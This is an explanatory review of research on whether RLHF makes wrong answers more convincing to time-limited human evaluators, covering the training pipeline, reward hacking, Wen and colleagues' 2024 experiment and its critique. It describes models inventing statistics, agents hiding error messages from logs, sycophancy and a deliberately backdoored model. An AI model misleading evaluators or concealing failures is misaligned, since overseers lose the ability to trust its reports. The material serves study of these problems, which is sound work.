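# Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators?

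## RLHF and the measures of evaluator error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people approve of. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers, then adjust the model so that people judge its answers more favourably. The method suits goals such as helpfulness or a fitting tone, which people can recognise more easily than they can write down as a formula. Its main weakness is that people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

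Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made time-limited evaluators accept more wrong answers in reading comprehension and programming, while the model's accuracy barely changed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and argued that bugs in the training setup may account for much of the result.

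### The training pipeline

After its first training on web text, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and ends up listing kinds of calendar year. Training such a model to answer questions takes several more stages, together called post-training. The standard RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail.

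RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and in RLHF an action is a whole answer.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so the training data contained considerable disagreement.

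People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer during training, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt x and an answer and puts out a single number r. For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer a to answer b, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores then works as a prediction. A gap of 0 means an even chance that a person prefers a, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a is correct. Correctness counts only so far as it moved the contractor's choice, and the instructions to contractors matter here: Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness when they collected training data, and to truthfulness and harmlessness only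 in the final evaluation.

Reward models imitate human evaluators only roughly, but training with them can still help. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text (21% against 41%). Contractors counted the made-up facts, so the comparison leaves out any they failed to notice.

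In the last stage the policy writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts. No person reads them. The reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO first works out each token's "advantage", A, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. Large adjustments based on one batch of answers tend to wreck a policy, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, capped the incentive. With ρ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

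min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy produced it. If its advantage is positive, the objective offers nothing for raising the probability beyond 0.12. The cap made a large difference on the seven simulated robotics tasks that Schulman and colleagues used as a test. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any restraint −0.39, mostly because of a collapse on one task.

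Clipping compares the policy with itself a moment earlier, and many small steps can still carry it a long way. RLHF therefore adds a second restraint, a penalty on the distance from the initial policy:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers written by the current policy, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and initial policies assign to answer y given prompt x. The penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3, and so lowers the reward by 2.3β. Lambert writes of a "KL budget" that developers choose how to spend, and later sections use KL divergence in this sense, as a measure of how much optimisation a policy has undergone. The penalty exists because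 the reward model becomes unreliable when the policy is optimised too hard against it. It limits how far the policy moves in any direction, so it penalises a shift towards correct answers as much as an equally large shift towards answers that merely look correct.

Much post-training in 2026 uses AI judges or automatic checks alongside human feedback. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) notes that much preference data now comes from AI systems, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls automatically verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for training reasoning. Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

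### Three rewards

The RLHF pipeline optimises a score that is two steps removed from correctness. Wen and colleagues distinguish three levels of reward, which I will call the true reward, the human reward and the training reward instead of using their symbols.

The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Researchers determine it from a gold label, a verdict they treat as the truth. For programming problems, Wen and colleagues got this label by running the full set of unit tests, which are short checks that feed a program an input and compare its output with the right one. Each problem had 34 tests on average. The human reward is one evaluator's verdict, given within a time limit. Here the evaluator was a programmer who had ten minutes and could write a few tests. The training reward is a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward. It usually comes from a reward model,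 but for programming Wen and colleagues used a fixed rule that the program had to pass the two simplest tests in the set.

Training directly raises the third of these scores. Raising it without raising the true reward is reward hacking. The human reward may or may not rise as well, because an answer that fools a reward model doesn't necessarily fool a person.

Fooling the reward model is often easy. A 2017 summarising system, which Wen and colleagues cite, learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by producing barely readable text. The harm was limited because anyone who looked at the output could see the problem and reject it. People are harder to fool because the policy learns from the training reward and never receives the verdicts of the people who evaluate it afterwards. It can fool them only if what it learned from the reward model's imitation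 of human judgment carries over to them. If it does, the usual safeguard of spot-checking a few answers also fails, because the developer who checks them is another human evaluator with limited time.

### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry, for answers that mislead people and that arise from training in which the reward, data and prompts were all innocuous. In one of their examples, a model trained with RLHF used invented statistics to defend a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

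Intended sophistry is behaviour that researchers deliberately induce to study it. In 2024, for example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, though they did not measure whether the code fooled human reviewers. Such work can show that a model is capable of the behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces it.

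"Unintended" means that the developers did not set out to produce sophistry. An answer can count as sophistry regardless of any motives inside the model and whether or not anything in the network represents the answer as false. But the label depends on the training having been ordinary, so bugs in the setup would matter a great deal.

### Counting the evaluators' mistakes

Testing for the effect means comparing the human reward with the true one, answer by answer. Write acc for accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Four further quantities describe the evaluators:

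- The approval rate is the share of all answers that evaluators judge correct.
- The evaluation error rate is the share of all answers on which their verdict differs from the gold label.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that they accept.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that they accept.

The denominators differ, and that is easy to miss. If evaluators accept 20 wrong answers out of 100 answers in total, of which 50 are wrong, the false positive rate is 40%, while those mistakes add only 20 points to the error rate. Two identities tie the quantities together:

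approval = acc × TPR + (1 − acc) × FPR

error = acc × (1 − TPR) + (1 − acc) × FPR

Accepted wrong answers push both totals up. Accepted correct answers raise approval and lower error.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them correct, both before and after RLHF. Before training, evaluators accept 35 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so approval is 55%. They have also rejected 15 correct answers, which makes the error rate 35%. After training, approval stands at 65%. The same rise could come about in several ways:

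| Case | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | FPR | Approval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40% | 55% | 35% |
| Only wrong answers become more convincing | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| All answers become more convincing | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Only correct answers become more convincing | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40% | 65% | 25% |

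A developer who tracked only approval would record the same ten-point improvement in every case. In the last case the gain is real, because people have become better at recognising good answers. When all answers become more convincing, evaluators are more lenient and make as many mistakes as before, but their false positive rate rises. Approval, error and false positives all rise together only when the wrong answers alone become more convincing. If accuracy is fixed, the rise in approval plus the rise in error equals twice the number of extra wrong answers accepted per hundred. Here, 10 + 10 = 20, so evaluators accept ten more wrong answers.

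Better accuracy would also raise approval, but by much less than the gain in accuracy. These evaluators accept 40% of wrong answers and 70% of correct ones, so a ten-point rise in approval would take about 33 more correct answers per hundred. A gain of one or two points in accuracy would be too small to produce it.

Wen and colleagues report accuracy, approval, error and false positives. Their printed formulas for the last two use the symbol for the training reward where the meaning requires the one for the human reward. They calculate the false positive rate only on questions that the initial and the trained policy both got wrong. Without this restriction, training could distort the comparison by correcting the easy mistakes and leaving wrong answers on harder questions, where evaluators make more mistakes anyway. Because of the restriction, the published false positive rates cover fewer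 questions than the approval and error rates, and will not fit the two identities exactly.

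## Why training for approval can make wrong answers convincing

The RLHF objective is average reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that best meets it gives the same answers as the initial policy, but gives high-scoring ones more often. If the reward follows approval, wrong answers that people accept become more common for the same reason that right answers do.

### How training reweights answers

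Take a single prompt, and let π₀(y) be the initial probability of answer y and r(y) its reward. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. Call this policy π\*. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and putting that into the RLHF objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

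For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If answer a scores β higher than answer b, training multiplies the odds of a against b by about 2.7. Halving β squares this multiplier. Whether an answer is true affects the multiplier only through its score r, just as it affects the reward model's loss only through r.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the initial policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. With a reward based on approval, that would be the answer people are most likely to approve.

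### A worked example

Suppose a model always solves half of its questions and can never solve the other half. Evaluators accept 80% of its right answers. Before RLHF, 80% of its wrong answers are clumsy, and evaluators accept 20% of those. The other 20% are convincing, and evaluators accept 80% of them, the same rate as for right answers.

Training doesn't change the answers in the solved half, because they all earn the same reward. In the other half, it multiplies the odds of a convincing answer by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. Half the wrong answers are now convincing, so the false positive rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%.

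| Odds multiplied by | Convincing share of wrong answers | False positive rate | Approval | Error rate | Accuracy | KL on the unsolved half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 20% | 32% | 56% | 26% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0.22 nats |
| 16 | 80% | 68% | 74% | 44% | 50% | 0.83 nats |
| Ceiling | 100% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.61 nats |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) If the reward is the evaluators' acceptance rate, convincing answers score 0.6 higher than clumsy ones, and the middle two rows correspond to β of about 0.43 and 0.22.

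Training changes the mix of answers the policy produces, not how the evaluators judge them or how persuasive any individual answer is. The evaluators would still reject four out of five clumsy answers, but the policy now produces few of them. This change in the mix is enough to make the evaluators unreliable. At the start, they accept right answers 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference falls to 12 points in the third row and to zero at the ceiling, where a verdict of "correct" is no evidence that an answer is correct. A developer who tested the evaluators on the initial policy's answers would have found them right 74% of the time and might reasonably have gone ahead with training.

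Each further point of approval also requires more KL divergence than the last. A gain of 9 points takes 0.22 nats, and a gain of 18 points takes almost four times as much. Korbak and colleagues cite RLHF experiments with a similar pattern, in which reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### What the model can do and what the judge can recognise

Making half the questions impossible guarantees the outcome in this example. Suppose instead that on this half the policy starts with 10% right answers, 20% convincing wrong ones and 70% clumsy wrong ones. Evaluators still accept the right and the convincing wrong answers equally often. If training multiplies the odds of both by 16 relative to clumsy answers, the policy ends up with 29% right answers and 58% convincing wrong ones. Accuracy on these questions nearly triples, but there are still two convincing wrong answers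 for every right one. More training won't change that ratio, because both kinds earn the same reward.

If the evaluators improve a little and accept only 50% of the convincing wrong answers, the same β yields 52% right answers. Halving β raises that share to 87%, and lowering it further moves the share towards 100%. The same training pressure did not improve accuracy in the first example.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the model can produce right answers at least some of the time, and whether the judge, a person or a program, can tell them from the wrong answers the model could give instead. Missing text can make both conditions fail, so the passages that Chandna and colleagues found to be missing from the 2024 pipeline matter to the dispute over its results.

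The false positive rate can rise even when both conditions are met. In the improved case, it rises from 27% to 45% on the hard half as accuracy climbs to 87%, because the few wrong answers left are mostly the convincing ones. Meanwhile, accepted wrong answers fall from 24 to 6 per hundred answers. A higher false positive rate means that a user who gets a wrong answer is more likely to accept it, but on its own it doesn't show that training has made users worse off.

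Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put both conditions into one equation. They study GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and favours those above the group's average. If p is the share of wrong answers on a prompt, their model gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is negative, they take over. Noise in the verdicts changes only the speed, so long as J keeps its sign. And if p is exactly 1, nothing moves, however good the judge is, because training has no right answer to reinforce. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier. In their test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted pass and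 fail signals, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

Most judges do better than chance, so the equation would be reassuring if their mistakes were random, with every wrong answer equally likely to be accepted. But people's mistakes aren't random, and neither were the evaluators' mistakes in the worked example, where J started at 0.48 and shrank as the policy shifted.

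Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how training is affected when a checker's mistakes follow a pattern. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a correct checker to which they deliberately added errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. These final accuracies are reported in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

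Rewarding the two words harmed the models differently because each word tended to come with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. From runs with many other trigger phrases, Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to go with right or wrong answers. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but training ended up worse.

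### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a limit on the gap between approval and accuracy. It follows from the identity for approval in the previous section. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

approval − acc = (1 − acc) × FPR − acc × (1 − TPR)

The first term on the right is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. The false positive rate cannot exceed 1, and the second term can only reduce the total, so

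approval − acc ≤ 1 − acc

This result is modest, because adding accuracy to both sides leaves only the fact that approval cannot exceed 100%. It is useful because it shows that approval can overstate accuracy by more when accuracy is low. The gap can be at most 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, however persuasive its mistakes, but as large as 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time. In Zhou's own training runs against AI judges, the gap came close to the limit where accuracy was low.

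In the worked example, the gap rises from 6 points before training to 15 and then 24. Its ceiling is 30 points rather than the limit of 50, because evaluators reject a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of even the convincing wrong ones. The gap also understates how often evaluators are mistaken, because the right answers they reject partly offset the wrong answers they approve. Before training, 26% of their verdicts are wrong, but the gap is only 6 points.

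Zhou derives a different limit for a judge that works out its own answer first and accepts only a match. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. The policy can't raise that rate by writing more persuasively, provided that the judge reaches its answer independently.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

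The evaluators discussed so far could see the whole answer. When a model searches the web or runs commands on a computer, evaluators may see only its report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in that situation.

In this model, the evaluator cares about what really happened, which has value G, but sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief from each log about what might have happened, and prefers whichever of two logs has the higher expected G under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs, which is how good each course of events looks to the evaluator, and trains the policy to maximise it.

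Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes in two. The overestimation error is the amount by which events look better than they are, and the underestimation error is the amount by which they look worse. Averaged over everything a policy does, they satisfy

average G_obs − average G = overestimation − underestimation

If no policy is both truly best and best-looking, then moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the average G_obs and lowers the average G. The left-hand side grows, so the right-hand side must grow too, through more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification", because the policy gives up real value to make a good impression. Their definition of deception does not require the model to intend it.

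When answers are either right or wrong and evaluators either accept or reject them, this result is the same as Zhou's identity. Average overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and average underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, evaluators must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

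In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics software and can add a fragment to its command that hides any error messages from the log. An evaluator who sees no errors in the log must guess whether the agent skipped a step or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the policy that looks best to them is one that hides its errors.

Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always help. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who takes the missing message to mean that the agent skipped the job will push the policy towards printing long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the work.

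The evaluator in this model never learns how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would not have this problem, because they would know how often its clean logs conceal a failure. Real evaluators form their expectations from other AI models or earlier versions of the same one, and training can make those expectations outdated.

Lang and colleagues tested whether training could allow for what the evaluator can't see, using four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. A corrected version, which was given the evaluator's exact beliefs, found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even with those beliefs, some feedback doesn't determine the evaluator's values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs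 can't show how much the evaluator minds the suppression.

These results assume that the policy is optimal for the learned reward, that observations are fully determined by events, and that the evaluator has unlimited patience. They show which way the reward pushes a policy. They don't cover people who have the whole text but too little time to read it, though the effect on what they know may be much the same.

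### When training amplifies a trait

The reweighting formula also gives an exact condition for when a habit spreads. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it in order to study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but it applies to any trait. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

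where the covariance is over the initial policy's answers. Training amplifies the trait if answers that have it carry more weight, on average, than answers that lack it. In the worked example with odds multiplied by 4, the trait is being convincing, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (4 − 1) = 0.48, and Z is 1.6. The change is 0.30, which takes the share of convincing answers from 20% to 50%, as in the table.

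When the pressure is light, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, and the trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average. Under heavy pressure, the top scores matter more than the averages, and the direction can reverse. In a hypothetical case, answers without invented statistics all score 0. Of the answers with them, one in ten is brilliant and scores 5, while the rest are obvious fakes and score −1, for an average of −0.4. Under light pressure (β = 10), training makes invented statistics slightly rarer. Under heavy pressure (β = 1), it multiplies their odds by about 15, almost entirely because of the brilliant tenth. Someone who checked early in training, while the pressure was still light, would have wrongly concluded that training makes invented statistics rarer.

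Choosing the best of N answers by reward follows a similar rule, so the mechanism doesn't require training. It does require a reward that favours the trait. In RLHF, that preference comes from human comparisons between an answer that has the trait and one that lacks it. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward may not favour the trait even if answers with it win most of these comparisons, because a few losses by a wide margin can outweigh many narrow wins.

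The formula also holds if g is the probability that a person accepts the answer and the average runs over wrong answers only. In that case, training raises the false positive rate on a given question when, among the wrong answers the initial policy might give, those that people accept more readily also carry more weight. If the reward is human approval itself, this is always true unless people accept all the wrong answers equally often. With a reward model in between, it is true only if the model tends to give higher scores to the wrong answers that people accept more readily. Wen and colleagues expect this because a reward model learns from human verdicts and so inherits their weaknesses, but that is a hypothesis about people and data that doesn't follow from the algebra.

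### How large the effect is

Theory is compatible with almost any size of effect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) establishes conditions under which endlessly optimising a reward that leaves out some of what people value drives overall value arbitrarily low, but real training is far from endless. The result of the worked example also depends heavily on the starting share of convincing answers. If they made up 2% of the wrong answers at the start instead of 20%, multiplying their odds by 16 would raise the false positive rate from 21% to 35%, instead of from 32% to 68%. The starting share for a real task can only be known by measuring it, and the formula describes the end point of ideal training, which PPO only approaches.

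An experiment with naturally occurring mistakes found very little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python problems, rewarding one group for passing each problem's original tests (about three) and another for passing around a hundred tests per problem. The weak tests let wrong programs through, much as the two simplest tests did for Wen and colleagues, and inflated the reward by 8.37 points. About half of the suspect programs that earned this extra reward were wrong. Yet on new problems, the group trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and wrong programs that passed the weak tests became no more common over 400 training steps. The models were already making the same errors before training.

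Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so larger models or longer training might behave differently. Nobody tested whether the wrong programs would have fooled a person. Still, the result shows that a reward with flaws a model can exploit does not always quickly produce a policy that increasingly exploits them.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile such findings with the collapses elsewhere by arguing that how often a judge makes mistakes matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. They also note that almost all published error rates come from judges tested on a fixed set of answers, but the answers change during training. In the worked example, the evaluators would have misjudged 26% of answers in a fixed test set, and later 44% of the trained model's answers.

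## The 2024 experiment with human evaluators

Only experiments with people can show how large the effect is in practice. Wen and colleagues posted one such study in September 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They trained small language models on three rewards designed to approximate human approval, then had people spend about 150 hours judging answers from before and after training.

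### The tasks

The reading comprehension questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers with no time limit determined the correct option for each question. These labels are good but not perfect. *QuALITY* (2021), which introduced the questions, reports that individual readers rated 95.1% of the easier questions and 92.8% of the harder ones as answerable and unambiguous. Most questions also require more than finding one sentence, and the readers rated 81.3% of the harder ones as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context.

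The original questions have four options. Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so a guesser would be right half the time. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it. Only the pick counts towards accuracy, regardless of how good the argument is.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from websites such as Codeforces and Kattis. The problems range from introductory exercises to university-level competition problems, according to *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). The gold labels were fairly strict because a program had to pass every test to count as correct, and the problems in the experiment had 34 tests on average, compared with 21.2 in the standard APPS test set.

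### Models and rewards

The initial policy for reading was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, which Wen and colleagues first trained to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. PPO then optimised the policies against one of three rewards:

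| Task | Training reward | Human data behind the reward | Prompts used in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Task-specific reward model | 8,525 judged answers with arguments | 8,525 |
| Reading | General reward model | 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena | 8,525 |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | A pilot study of how evaluators test programs | 2,165 |

The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected for a 2024 debate experiment, in which people judged arguments by humans and by GPT-4. Those people had no time limit, unlike the evaluators who later judged the trained policy. The general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Most of those votes weren't on questions about long passages, so this reward model is closer to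 what a developer would use for an all-purpose chatbot. Chandna and colleagues later discovered from the code that neither reward model received the passage when it scored an answer.

Wen and colleagues based the two-test rule on a pilot study because no large set of human verdicts on programs existed. Evaluators in the pilot checked each program with 2.4 tests on average and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the initial policy passed.

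The rule imitated the evaluators well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, while two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so running two easy tests would have predicted an evaluator's verdict better than knowing whether the program worked.

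This makes the programming run close to a direct test of training on human judgments, but it also means the reward had a known weakness from the start. Wen and colleagues still classify the result as unintended because they copied the weakness from real evaluators rather than designing it to produce misleading programs.

### The evaluators

The reading evaluators were freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, all native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Wen and colleagues hired 45, gave each ten practice arguments, and kept 35. They dismissed those with very low accuracy, especially people who simply agreed with the model. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept 10. They dismissed the others for cheating with ChatGPT or testing the programs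 carelessly. If anything, this screening should have made the remaining evaluators harder to fool than an unselected group.

Each reading evaluator had three minutes to consider a question, its two options, the passage, and the policy's chosen answer and its argument for it. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to search it rather than read it all. Programming evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

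The evaluators did not know which policy had written an answer. No evaluator judged the same question twice, so different people judged the two policies' answers to each question.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, and 50% ("unsure") or lower counted as rejection. The false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how much an evaluator's confidence changed. If a wrong answer would have been rated 50% before RLHF and the new version is rated 75%, that adds one false positive, the same as a change from 0% to 100%.

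Reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. In programming, confidence affected the pay:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% sure either way | $9 | $1 |
| 75% sure either way | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. The incentive to claim certainty was very strong. A student whose verdict has probability p of being right can expect 1 + 8p dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2p for claiming 75% confidence, so certainty pays better whenever p is above one in six. A student with no idea would average $5 by guessing with full confidence, compared with $3 at 75% and $2 for answering "unsure".

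### Which questions they judged

For each reward, evaluators judged the initial and trained policies' answers to 250 questions. Wen and colleagues chose 200 questions that both policies got right or both got wrong, with a balance between the two, and 50 that only one policy got right. They then reweighted the verdicts to match the real proportions of each kind of question when calculating accuracy, approval and error rates.

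The false positive rate needed no such adjustment, because it uses only the questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 per reward. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong option, so both policies had picked it, and the evaluators saw two arguments for the same wrong answer. Any difference in how often they accepted it must come from the arguments, apart from chance differences between the evaluators. The comparison is less clean in programming, where the two policies could fail in different ways.

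The sampling scheme has some drawbacks. About half the answers shown were correct, whereas only about 35% of the initial policy's programs were correct according to a check that Chandna and colleagues ran on the published model. Seeing so many working programs may have made students more lenient. Reweighting can't undo that, though the effect should have been about the same for both policies' programs. The 50 questions on which the policies differed may also carry a lot of weight. If such questions made up half of the full set, each would count four times as much as one of the other 200, and the approval and error rates would be about as precise as rates from 160 equally weighted questions.

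### The results

Under all three rewards, people approved of more answers after training and made more mistakes:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | Nearly flat | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | −1.8 points | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | Nearly flat | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

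Some of the misleading reading answers relied on invented or selectively quoted evidence, and incorrect programs tended to be harder to read after training.

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false positives as "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS. These are percentage-point increases, from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 29.6% to 47.9%. A relative increase of 24.1% would have raised the QuALITY rate only to about 51%. Gizmodo confused the two in *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows*, reporting that people were 24 percent more likely to approve a wrong answer. They were 59% more likely to do so in the task-specific setup, and 62% more likely to accept a wrong program. The abstract also omits the result for the general reward model, a rise of 23.5 points, or 50%.

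With the general reward model, the policy's accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and about 50% after, according to Chandna and colleagues. Both figures are close to chance, since the questions had two options. The evaluators didn't do much better, judging the initial policy's answers correctly only 57% to 59% of the time even though they had the passage in front of them.

When half the answers are correct, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals 100% minus twice the error rate. This difference measures how well evaluators can tell right answers from wrong ones. Before training with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. After training, they accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, which is worse than chance. With the general reward, the difference shrank from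 about 18 points to 4.

If about 35% of the programs are correct, someone who rejects every program without looking at it is wrong about 35% of the time. The students did slightly better than that on programs the model wrote before RLHF, with an error rate of 31.3%, and clearly worse on programs it wrote afterwards, with an error rate of 45.7%.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how policies depend on their rewards, cites the results for the general reward model as evidence of a "performance illusion" and argues that the policy shifted abruptly to a new, persuasive style. The results are consistent with an illusion of progress, but they can't establish that the shift was abrupt. Wen and colleagues report human verdicts only from before and after training, and a gradual shift would have produced the same results.

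### How precise the numbers are

A rise from 41 to 65 accepted answers out of 100 is large, but 100 questions is a small sample. A rough standard error can be estimated by assuming that each reward has exactly 100 questions that both policies answered wrongly, that each answer received one verdict, and that the verdicts are independent. One verdict per answer is consistent with the 150 hours of evaluation. Three rewards, 250 questions and two policies come to 1,500 verdicts, which would take about 126 hours at the evaluators' speed.

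If p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates before and after training, the standard error of the change is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100)

which is about 6.8 points for each of the three rewards. The 95% intervals for the rise in false positives are then about 11 to 38 points for the task-specific reward, 10 to 37 for the general one and 5 to 32 for programming. None of them includes zero, but all are wide. The programming result is compatible with a modest effect as well as a very large one.

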